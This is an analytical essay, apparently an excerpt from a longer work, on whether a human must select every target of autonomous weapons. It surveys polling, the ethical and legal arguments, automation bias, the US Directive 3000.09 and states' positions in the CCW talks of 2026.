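Ipsos has run several polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* (Ipsos, 2019) reports that opposition to the use of lethal autonomous weapons was 56% in January 2017 and 61% in the next poll, which covered 26 countries. In December 2020 Ipsos surveyed nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries, and *Killer Robots Survey Shows Opposition Remains Strong* (Human Rights Watch, 2021) reports that 62% were opposed, 21% in favour and 17% unsure. A majority was opposed in every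 country except France (47%) and India (36%). The campaign wanted this outcome, but the question was fairly neutral. It described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and explained how they differ from the drones of the time.

A more recent survey gives a less clear-cut picture. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The lowest-rated use in every country was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention, but its average rating was below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper mistakenly gives the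 midpoint as 3.5.) The researchers expect that an offensive system would have met more principled resistance.

They also asked whether people objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions. Those who did tended to rate the fully autonomous system lower, but general belief in the benefits of AI predicted the rating about four times as strongly. A person's view of a weapon that selects its own targets may therefore depend more on their opinion of AI in general than on a principle about killing.

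American polls show how much wording matters. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, commissioned a survey of 1,976 adults. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 79% want a human always to make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75% think AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. In a 2026 poll reported by Fox News, 93% of voters said that a human should have to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, yet about four in ten were comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons. Only 7% would leave the final say to AI alone, so at least around three in ten voters must have held both views. They may have imagined a weapon that needs human approval before it strikes, or they may have counted the order to launch it as the human decision, as Horowitz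 does.

Rivalry also changes people's answers. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) describes a Gallup poll in which 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons for use in conflicts and 39% supported it, but opinion shifted when respondents considered that another country might be working on them. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* quotes Horowitz as saying in a lecture that people's moral qualms "go away" once they hear that adversaries are already deploying the technology.

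In a survey experiment published in 2016, Horowitz tested how context affects support for autonomous weapons. He asked one group, without any scenario, whether they approved of the United States developing them. In this group 48% were opposed, 38% in favour and 15% unsure, according to Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016). Other respondents read scenarios that varied in whether the weapons would protect American personnel on ships and bases or be used to attack, and in whether they were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons seemed more necessary, according to Horowitz's *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016). His respondents were a convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to recruit, so the exact percentages may not hold for Americans generally.

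The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose 2013 survey had found that most Americans opposed such weapons, wrote the Duck of Minerva critique. She objected that Horowitz's scenarios presented possible advantages as facts and never mentioned malfunctions or dead civilians. Millar and Moon add that a respondent who approves of a weapon "to protect troops" may simply be approving of protecting troops. They imagine asking whether a government should use "phased cyclotrons" against terrorism, which people could support without knowing what one is.

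These are good reasons not to treat the experiment as a measure of the public conscience, but Horowitz says he never meant it as one, and that it is not a case for or against a ban. He wanted to test whether the opposition would hold up against arguments that politicians are likely to make. Some of it did not. A government that wanted these weapons would presumably choose the favorable scenario too.

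*Algorithmic Aversion?* reports a June 2022 experiment in which 999 American adults read a story about a United Nations-mandated force planning to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. They chose between a drone whose remote pilot picks the target and one that picks the target itself. With no information about errors, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. The odds of choosing it doubled when respondents read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and rose another tenfold when they read that the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to do so. Starting from 7%, those increases imply that roughly 13% and then 60% would choose it. A much larger accuracy advantage made no significant further difference, and neither did telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths.

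The effect of risk is not peculiar to Americans. Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four countries, and it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*

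Many people who say that a human *should* choose therefore seem to rely partly on a belief about what machines *can* do. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, also in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, respondents put the risk of misidentifying a target at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. Evidence about real drones could change that belief, and the preference for a human might well change too. But the preference probably wouldn't disappear, because even respondents who thought the two risks were about equal tended to prefer the piloted drone.

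## Why hold that a human must always choose the target?

People who prefer the piloted drone even when both drones carry the same risk of error must have a reason other than accuracy. Writers on autonomous weapons have offered several. One way to sort them is to imagine a perfectly accurate drone, which never mistakes a civilian for a soldier and never misses a surrender. Some of the reasons would still apply to that drone, while others would not and so grow weaker as software improves.

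### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, and the lawyer Christof Heyns, in a 2013 report to the United Nations Human Rights Council, gave this argument its best-known form. Heyns was then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings. The argument has three premises:

1. Killing a person is acceptable, even in war, only if somebody has considered that person's life and decided that there is good enough reason to take it.
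2. Only a being that understands what a life is worth can make that decision.
3. A machine has no such understanding.

If the premises are true, a drone wrongs the person it selects, even when that person is an enemy soldier whom a human could lawfully have shot. Human Rights Watch adds that the algorithms reduce people to data points. The argument applies even if the drone is perfectly accurate. Heyns wrote that if it is inherently wrong for machines to decide whom to kill, nothing else can justify using them, "no matter the level of technical competence at which they operate".

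However, ordinary warfare often fails to meet the standard in the first premise. An artillery crew fires at a map reference and may never learn who was there. If that is compatible with dignity, it is hard to see why a drone's attack isn't. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that people already delegate life-and-death decisions to air defences, and that a rule requiring human control could let people feel blameless while more people came to harm. The civilians who would die as a result have dignity too. Philosophers also disagree about the argument, and Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, cites Birnbacher and Pop among its critics.

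Heyns's report partly answers this question. Human soldiers are capable of depravity, but some show mercy that no rule requires, and a machine built to meet the legal minimum would never exceed it. A pilot watching a man through a drone's camera has a chance to show mercy that artillery crews rarely get, and a drone that selects its own targets removes that chance.

This still supports a narrower claim, that armies should keep a human choice where one is feasible. The case for that claim is strong for drones that hunt individual people at close range but weak for missiles fired at ships. It also doesn't settle how many additional deaths a society should accept to keep that choice.

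### The responsibility gap

In *Killer robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft run by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI identified them correctly, and perhaps calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should face trial when an AI does it.

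Sparrow's first premise is that in a just war somebody must be answerable for each death. An army that kills without anyone being answerable treats its enemies "like vermin", and leaves the families of the dead with no one to explain why they were killed. His second premise is that neither the programmers, the commander nor the machine can fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyers about the system's limits. They also built it to learn, so they could neither predict nor control what it did. The commander's orders influenced the machine but didn't determine its actions. The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts independently enough that the commander isn't in full control, but who doesn't understand the morality of killing well enough to take the blame.

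Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use that comparison against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. They argue that Kony is clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out, because he armed people who weren't fit to use weapons, and that anyone who launches an unfit drone is responsible in the same way. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also places responsibility in the military chain of command. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) rejects the starting point as incoherent, arguing that a machine can't make genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

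Simpson and Müller accept that autonomous weapons may cause deaths for which nobody is to blame, as bridge collapses can. Engineers build a bridge to withstand loads and floods up to a certain size. If a flood expected once in 300 years brings it down, the deaths may be nobody's fault, because the extra money for a stronger bridge could do more good elsewhere. Simpson and Müller would judge an autonomous weapon by whether it fails rarely enough and distributes the remaining risk fairly among soldiers and civilians.

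Sparrow considered blaming the commander but thought it unfair to punish officers for something they could not control. There is also a legal obstacle. According to Heyns's United Nations report, commanders answer for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known that it was coming, and they may not understand the software well enough to meet that condition. Someone could thus be morally responsible for a careless launch without any court being able to convict them. Heyns mentions possible remedies, such as naming a responsible person in advance, or fitting recorders and requiring someone to review the footage after every death.

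The responsibility gap is small for the drones that exist now. Sparrow concedes that existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range weapons that may go astray, where the officer who fires them is responsible. A drone that matches shapes against a target profile is much closer to an artillery shell than to the calculating aircraft he imagines. A perfectly accurate drone would close most of the remaining gap, since it would commit no crimes for anyone to be responsible for. The families of the people it killed would still deserve an explanation, but the officer who launched it could give them one.

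### The judgement that the law requires

A third argument starts from international humanitarian law, which requires those who plan or decide on an attack to judge whether it is lawful. That judgement depends on circumstances that no stored target profile can capture. The person who launches a search-and-strike drone doesn't know whom it will attack, so nobody judges whether it is lawful to attack that person at that moment.

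The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he means to sell them for his own gain, he keeps his protection from attack. If he is stealing them to help the enemy, he is taking part in the fighting and loses that protection while he does so. The two thefts could look identical on video. Asaro describes the three conditions in ICRC guidance for treating a civilian as a participant: the act must be likely to cause a certain level of harm, cause that harm directly, and be intended to help one side against the other. He contrasts these rules with those of chess, which players don't have to interpret.

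Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known algorithm could weigh conflicting legal perspectives and draw insight from them. That part of his argument is out of date, since language models can now produce a reasonable analysis of both thefts. But a cheap drone's computer would have to do this analysis in flight, from a few seconds of video that may not show the thief's purpose. A human pilot would have the same difficulty with the video, but can hold fire, ask someone or keep watching.

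Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, made the best-known legal defence of these weapons in 2013, in reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. He separates the lawfulness of a weapon from the lawfulness of its use. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can aim it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as the law requires. A drone that can't tell civilians from soldiers doesn't necessarily fail this test, because a commander could send it to desert or open sea where there are no civilians. Sending it to a town would be unlawful, and the commander would be accountable. On this view, the weapon never has to make a legal judgement, because the attacker makes it before launch. Schmitt also considered a ban premature, since it might deny armies a weapon that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives.

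Horowitz applies similar reasoning to an uncrewed aircraft that a commander has authorised to attack enemy bombers in an active war zone. He expects such weapons to work best where the battlefield is "cleaner". He calls an autonomous tank a harder case because it would face so many different situations and targets.

The ICRC agrees that a human always makes the decision to launch and that a commander can sometimes judge the strikes in advance. But it argues that judging every possible strike in advance is feasible only if the range of potential targets is narrow and their legal status is unlikely to change before the strike. Schmitt and the ICRC would probably agree about an enemy submarine in an empty sea. They disagree about how often a commander can honestly make that judgement, and most of all about strikes on people.

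A drone that made perfect legal judgements would remove the ICRC's practical worry, but it would not satisfy Asaro, who thinks that human judgement is part of what makes a decision just, much as a trial needs a human judge to be a trial. This argument is close to the dignity argument, and a reader who rejects one will probably reject the other.

### Why people are different from tanks

A tank will almost certainly still be a lawful target an hour after the drone takes off, but a soldier's status can change within seconds. Someone who was a lawful target at launch may be surrendering or unconscious when the drone arrives, and the law forbids attacking them in either condition.

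Software would have to recognise this change, and the ICRC explains why that is hard. The law prescribes no single way to surrender. Belgium and France interpret a white flag as surrender, Canada and the United States as a wish to negotiate. A soldier bending to put down a rifle may move much like one about to raise it. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently in pain or stagger towards the enemy's lines to get help. A programmer can't list every such case in advance.

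Using many drones makes this worse. It is illegal to fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, which lawyers call denying quarter. An army that sends a swarm of drones to attack people, knowing the drones can't recognise a surrender or a wound, may be denying quarter even if nobody has ordered it to.

Military objects also vary in how easily they can be confused with civilian ones. An enemy submarine's sonar signature is unlikely to match a merchant ship's, but a profile for utility trucks carrying soldiers could easily match similar trucks carrying fleeing families. The ICRC therefore treats tanks, radars and warships as lower-risk targets than civilian objects that an army has put to military use.

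The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the UN talks on these weapons, adds two concerns about what happens after a war. Police forces might adopt weapons that target people, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might also acquire these weapons.

For these reasons, the ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people, bans those whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and restricts the rest. Its official Laurent Gisel stressed in August that it does not want to ban them all, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Human Rights Watch also wants to prohibit systems that target people, citing dignity and the risk that algorithmic bias could make the software more likely to target one group than another. *Ethical and legal case against autonomy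 in weapons systems* reaches a similar position by considering both moral duties and likely consequences. It would allow full autonomy in some defensive weapons aimed at objects and limit it in lethal ones.

A drone that selects a tank kills its crew of three or four without anyone having considered their lives, just as it would if it had selected them on foot. The distinction between people and tanks follows from the legal argument, which concerns the risk of striking someone the law protects. But the dignity argument, at least in Asaro's form, requires a human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force, including attacks on tanks. Campaigners who cite dignity in support of the ICRC's line are therefore asking for less than their argument implies.

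### Escalation

If two hostile armies both deploy weapons that fire without human approval, a skirmish could grow into a war that neither government chose. One side's weapons might fire on a patrol that has strayed across a border, and the other side's weapons would fire back, each reacting faster than any officer could intervene. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* lists escalation, proliferation and arms races among the strategic reasons for a ban, and failures that cascade "at machine speed" among the military reasons.

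A drone that identifies targets with perfect accuracy could still start a war by attacking an enemy tank, even if the attack is lawful under the rules on targeting.

Asaro compares this with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive the Dow Jones share index down by about 1,000 points, or 9%. The index recovered most of the loss within the hour. An automatic five-second pause at a futures exchange helped stop the fall, but no institution could pause two armies at once.

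On the other hand, a government can find it easier to show restraint after losing a machine than after losing a pilot. When Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Donald Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing people would be disproportionate when the drone had nobody aboard. Commanders can also confine an autonomous weapon to a small area and a short time. And human soldiers have often started unintended fighting without autonomous weapons.

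The Iranian case also supports the other side of the argument, since it ended quietly only because a person decided how to respond. The danger is greatest where both the first shot and the response are automatic. That supports keeping people in charge of weapons along tense borders, at sea and near nuclear forces. The argument is much weaker on a front line where two armies already shell each other all day, because one more destroyed truck will not escalate anything. It also rests mostly on analogy, since no war is known to have started this way.

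A related worry is that governments may go to war more readily if they can send machines. Heyns took this seriously in his United Nations report. But the worry applies to remotely piloted drones too, so it doesn't show that a human must select each target.

### Mass killing by a few people

Each hand-flown drone needs a pilot, so a group that wanted to attack with 1,000 at once would need roughly 1,000 trained people willing to kill, any of whom might refuse, talk or go to the police. If the drones selected their own targets, a handful of people might be enough. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long argued that this would make them weapons of mass destruction, because the number of people they could kill would depend on how many drones somebody could buy. Unlike a nuclear weapon, they could also kill selectively.

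Better accuracy makes this danger worse. A crude drone might attack anyone in a street, while a very accurate one could pick out people by their uniform, apparent ethnicity or face.

The natural objection is that murderers won't obey a rule requiring them to choose each target. They can already use bombs and trucks, and much of the equipment for a drone that selects its own targets is sold openly. The small computers in the Russian Molniya drones at Zaporizhzhia were ordinary civilian products. Supporters of a ban reply that it would leave fewer finished weapons to steal, buy or copy. Asaro says that the bans on landmines and cluster munitions did not eliminate those weapons but made them harder to produce profitably.

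That reply is reasonable for complete military systems with tested software and warheads. It is less convincing for recognition software, which is easy to copy and has many peaceful uses. This argument supports controls on production and sale better than it supports a duty on soldiers to select each target, because an army could obey that duty while its suppliers sold the same drones to any buyer.

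### The case for letting the machine choose

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could break the laws of war less often than real soldiers, who are frightened, exhausted and sometimes vengeful. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. A robot would not panic or seek revenge and, as Heyns explains in his United Nations report, it has no life to protect. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot first to stay alive, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired at it.

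Arkin's design includes an "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack against coded versions of the law and the army's orders, and blocks any attack that breaks them. If such machines killed fewer civilians, the moral case for using them would be strong. Some lawyers think armies might even have a duty to use them, much as human rights groups have urged armies to prefer precise bombs to crude ones.

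Asaro replies that pilots who fly drones remotely are out of danger, so they should feel much less of the fear that causes such mistakes. He adds that software good enough to outperform people could advise them instead of replacing them. Both points have weaknesses. The Russian pilots behind the "human safari" attacks were in no immediate danger from the civilians they hunted, but still killed them. Advice from software requires a working link between the drone and a person, and armies want drones that select their own targets largely because jamming cuts that link.

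But a governor can block an attack on a surrendering soldier only if the drone recognises the surrender, and no combat report so far shows a drone doing that. The army also writes the governor's rules. A command that wants to terrorise civilians could leave out the rules that protect them, and the drones would carry out attacks that a soldier might refuse. Arkin's claim is therefore best understood as conditional. If, in the conditions where the army will use it, a drone makes fewer unlawful attacks than the people it replaces, every objection that rests on accuracy fails. Nobody has published enough evidence to show that any drone meets this condition.

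The argument from survival applies even if the machine is no better than a soldier. Ukraine is fighting a larger invader that jams its drones and has more people to send to the front. If a self-selecting drone can stop an assault when a piloted one can't, giving it up means more Ukrainian deaths and perhaps the loss of the country. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, describes the view that the whole ethical debate is a peacetime luxury. It quotes Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh: "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible."

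That may well be right as a prediction. Sparrow foresaw the same pressure in 2007, writing that once one country could deploy weapons without human oversight, all countries would have a powerful incentive to follow. But the argument has limits as a justification, because the laws of war bind a country fighting for its life as much as its attacker, and civilians need those laws most in such wars. In 1996 the International Court of Justice declined to say whether a state could ever lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, so the legal question is not entirely closed. Most of what Ukraine needs doesn't depend on the answer, however. The survival argument is strong for attacks on armoured vehicles and on a stretch of front that civilians have left, but it doesn't justify sending such a drone into an inhabited town.

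Ukraine's own rules also count against the idea that a country fighting for survival has no choice but to let drones select their own targets. According to UNITED24 Media, its defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stages. If Kokhanovskyy's account of the Bakhmut test is true, at least one unit has operated without that check, but the government has still kept the requirement during the war.

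### What counts as choosing

Both sides can say that a human chooses the target, because they mean different things. Asaro's definition is the strictest and requires an informed, considered human decision about the lives at stake in every use of force. Taken literally, it would rule out much artillery fire and bombing, as well as self-selecting drones. At the other extreme, a person chooses the target just by deciding to deploy the weapon. By that definition, a human chooses the target of Horowitz's missile, but also the target of a landmine.

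A workable meaning lies between the two. A person chooses a target if they pick out a particular object, person or position, know enough to judge whether attacking it is lawful, and have the time and freedom to decide against it. An artillery officer who orders fire on an enemy gun position can meet this standard without seeing the gunners. Someone who launches a drone to attack any tank in a valley doesn't meet it, although the launch may be lawful.

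Saying that the drone chooses is also slightly misleading, since its software only matches sensor readings to a profile. The stronger objection to a search-and-strike drone is that nobody chooses the particular person it kills.

Many military writers think that even the middle standard is too strict. According to Horowitz, the American government has consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control" because it implies more supervision than many existing weapons have. He rejects talk of loops for much the same reason. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) calls it paradoxical to develop autonomous systems and then restrict their autonomy to satisfy a control requirement. This objection has some merit, because a weapon that must wait for approval loses much of its value under jamming. But it isn't contradictory to add a safeguard that reduces performance, just as it isn't contradictory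 to put brakes on a fast car.

### Approval in name only

If a person must have information, time and freedom to refuse, pressing an approval button is not enough. Asaro warned that a badly trained person who confirms a stream of targets on a screen "may be no better than an automaton". One cause is what psychologists call *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it against other evidence.

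Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people rely on a computer aid in an experiment published in 1999. Student volunteers did a simulated flying task in which they watched gauges and responded to certain readings. Half of them also had a computer aid that told them when to respond. The aid was usually right, and the gauges were always right. Students with the aid noticed only 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges in front of them contradicted it.

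These were students with little at stake, so the percentages won't carry over to soldiers. Experience may help. In 2024 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries tried to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Automation bias was strongest among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew the most. Real operators, though, have less time than the students did. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and a person approved the shot, which killed both airmen. The British inquiry noted that the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system.

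Hoskins goes further, calling the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument". He told UNITED24 Media that the operator is under constant pressure to defer to the AI's speed and authority. If the operator agrees with the AI and is right, everyone is happy, but an operator who disagrees and is right changes nothing. He might have added that an operator who wrongly overrules the AI has let an enemy escape and will have to explain why. All this gives a sensible operator a reason to click "approve". The approval still has some value, since the Skitka volunteers rejected about a third of the bad advice, and a drone with no operator would have acted on all of it.

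The most disputed example from a recent war is Lavender, a system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. It helped to produce names but was not a weapon, and people carried out the strikes. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and Local Call, relying on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The disputed figures are a list of as many as 37,000 people, an error rate of about 10%, and approvals that took around 20 seconds, which one source said he spent mainly on checking that the target was male.

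If those figures are right, one officer could approve the entire list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, and about 3,700 people would be listed by mistake. Checking that a target is male would catch few of those mistakes.

The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender exists but rejected this description. It called Lavender "a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", said its systems help human analysts rather than replace them, and dismissed the reported figures as "baseless in fact". The agreement of six insiders is serious evidence, but outsiders can't check their claims or the military's denial. An article in The Cove, a professional discussion site for the Australian Army, sets out both accounts and argues that even on the Israeli account, the approval procedure lacks the kind of documentation that would withstand independent review.

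That article also proposes ways to make approval more meaningful. Before a strike, a legal officer would ask whether evidence "independent of the AI" shows that the target is lawful. A second officer would have to agree to riskier strikes, and staff would record the model, its confidence score and what people did to verify the target. These checks could work in a command centre, though the article's imagined commander has only 90 seconds to decide and the lawyer only 30. The operator of a drone that proposes targets is in a worse position, with no lawyer present and video that may be about to cut out. The operator may also have nothing to check the software's label against except the picture it labelled.

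## What have states actually promised?

No treaty specifically forbids a drone that selects its own targets, but governments have made many commitments about human judgement and control, ranging from treaties to conference speeches. The value of each commitment depends on what it requires and how easily the government can withdraw it.

### From treaties to speeches

A treaty is the strongest form of commitment. It binds a state under international law, and the state can leave only by following the proper procedure. A national law binds a government's own officials, and courts may enforce it, but the legislature can repeal it without another country's consent. A military directive binds the issuing office's subordinates, and that office can rewrite it. A political declaration has no legal force, so a government that breaks one mostly risks its reputation. A speech or policy paper records what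 a government intends at the time.

| Form | Who can undo it | What exists for self-selecting drones |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | A member state, by formal withdrawal | The general law of war, but no specific ban |
| National law | The legislature | American duties to report to Congress |
| Military directive | The ministry that issued it | US Directive 3000.09; Ukraine's rule that a person must verify targets |
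| Political declaration | Any government that endorsed it | The US-led declaration of 2023; the UN expert report of September 2026 |
| Speech or policy paper | The government of the day | Britain's statement that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons |

This ranking orders promises by how hard they are to undo, not by how much they demand. A directive with exact requirements may restrain an army more than a vague treaty does, at least until someone rewrites the directive.

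Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty on the law of war, requires its members to check whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Members carry out these checks themselves and need not publish the results. The United States, Israel, India and Turkey have not joined the treaty.

The best-known political declaration on the subject is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. The endorsing states agree to use military AI lawfully, to have senior officials oversee its riskiest uses, and to build in safeguards such as the ability to switch a system off, but they do not agree to have a person select each target.

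### The American directive

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not define "appropriate". An officer who sets the area, time and target profile for a search-and-strike drone before launch could meet that standard without picking a target. The directive does not ban any weapon, though it is often taken for a ban on autonomous weapons.

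The directive adds a senior review. Suppose the US Air Force wants a drone that searches for enemy trucks and attacks them by itself. Before formal development begins, three officials must approve it: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must verify, among other things, that the drone will complete its attacks within the area and time its commander intends, and will stop or ask an operator for more input if it cannot. They also check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

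The Air Force needs a second approval before it fields the drone, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research as one of the reviewers. By then the drone must have been tested in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to defeat it. The reviewers also look for evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves, and that trained operators understand it and have clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

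The review is fairly hard to evade by relabelling a weapon. A drone that can work in both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs approval, even if its users expect a person to choose the targets. If the Air Force later wants the truck-hunting drone to attack infantry, the new targets would probably differ enough to require both approvals again. Commanders in the field may not convert an exempt weapon into one that needs approval.

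The directive exempts several kinds of weapon. The main exemption covers supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at objects, such as incoming missiles, when an attack is too fast or too large for people to handle. The Phalanx gun is one example. The directive doesn't cover mines at all, and it applies only within the Department of Defense, so it doesn't bind the CIA, which has also carried out drone strikes.

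Any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause sets no time limit and does not define urgency. A large war, when an army would most want these drones, would almost certainly qualify. Even with a waiver, the law of war would still apply, and the directive would still require a separate legal review when the department acquires or modifies a weapon.

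The department's understanding of safety also allows considerable risk. It takes minimising failures to mean reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, rather than avoiding all risk by never attacking. That is a normal way to think about weapons, but it makes the directive a procedure for deciding which autonomous weapons are good enough, not a promise that a human will choose every target.

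In June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, set terms for companies that supply the government with AI and ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons by early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the revised directive. Under the defence act for fiscal 2024, the department must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the directive, but it does not have to tell the public by then.

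Congress could write the directive's rules into law, so that a president could no longer change them by memorandum. So far it has mainly asked for information. The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. At the start of December 2026, Congress had not finished the defence bill for fiscal 2027, so nothing in it yet bound the Pentagon.

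### Where other governments stand

Russia openly opposes new rules. A week after the UN expert group finished its report, delegates met in Geneva to prepare for the November conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript of the meeting, the Russian delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for additional restrictions and said autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. He agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Under that approach, Russia could count programming a V2U before launch as human control.

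Turkey, whose Kargu-2 appeared in the UN panel's report on Libya, has given one of the clearest statements of what a government thinks it has not promised. According to another UN transcript, it said on 4 September that it accepted the experts' text on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations. It added that references to control and human judgement should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey also holds that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

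Israel has long argued at the UN that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, and has stressed that more precise weapons could spare civilians. India wants to continue discussions. At the September meeting, the Indian delegate warned against stigmatising new technologies and asked for enough time for "structured and systematic" deliberation. He also suggested that states compare how they apply the agreed principles at home, which would create no new obligation.

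Britain and China both sound stricter than they are. The British government has said it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. But in its 2022 policy paper on military AI, the Ministry of Defence wrote that human involvement in selecting and attacking targets could consist of setting a system's operating limits in advance. That might allow a drone that finds and strikes its own targets, if it were confined to one valley for half an hour. In September Britain supported a new mandate for the talks that could command broad support, but did not call for a treaty.

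China told the expert group in 2022 that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate the "acceptable" ones. Under its proposal, a weapon is unacceptable only if it meets several conditions, including that nobody can stop it after activation and that it evolves by itself. Few real drones would meet all of them, so China could support the prohibition and still use most of what its companies build. In a brief statement in September, it asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

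Ukraine requires a person to verify targets, which is stricter on this point than the American directive. But the requirement is only a ministry rule, and an exception for tests, such as those in Crimea, can become quite broad when the tests take place in combat.

The United States takes a more cooperative tone at the UN than Russia does. In September the American delegate praised the expert report and asked for a body that would meet over several years, with subgroups for legal and technical problems and voluntary exchanges on national practice. But the United States prefers voluntary norms to new treaty prohibitions, according to the legal news service JURIST. Both countries consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters story carried by ThePrint. Their opponents want new rules to close the responsibility gap.

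### How one state can stop 128

States negotiate on these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The convention contains general rules, and its protocols restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A ban on autonomous weapons would therefore naturally take the form of a new protocol.

CCW meetings decide by consensus, meaning that the chair can adopt a text only if no party formally objects. A state can dislike a text and still let it pass, but the 127 other parties have to find wording that the most reluctant state will tolerate. A protocol binds only the states that choose to accept it, yet any party, including Russia, can prevent its adoption for everyone else.

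In the last week of the expert group's work, its chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, deleted a draft paragraph telling states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that could not be used lawfully. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He thought the weaker "should" might dilute existing duties. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion but accepted the draft as a compromise.

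As delegates worked late into the night of Friday 4 September, the chair proposed that they "stop the clock", a diplomatic convention that lets a meeting run past its deadline while officially remaining on the same day. This is probably why EJIL: Talk!'s international law analysis *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) dates the report's adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th.

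Russia, the United States, China and India all take part in the CCW, which works by consensus, and a rule they accept could affect far more drones than one written by states that have none. South Korea and South Africa argued in September against moving the talks elsewhere, partly because they want to keep the major powers involved. But consensus also lets those powers decide how much the rule contains.

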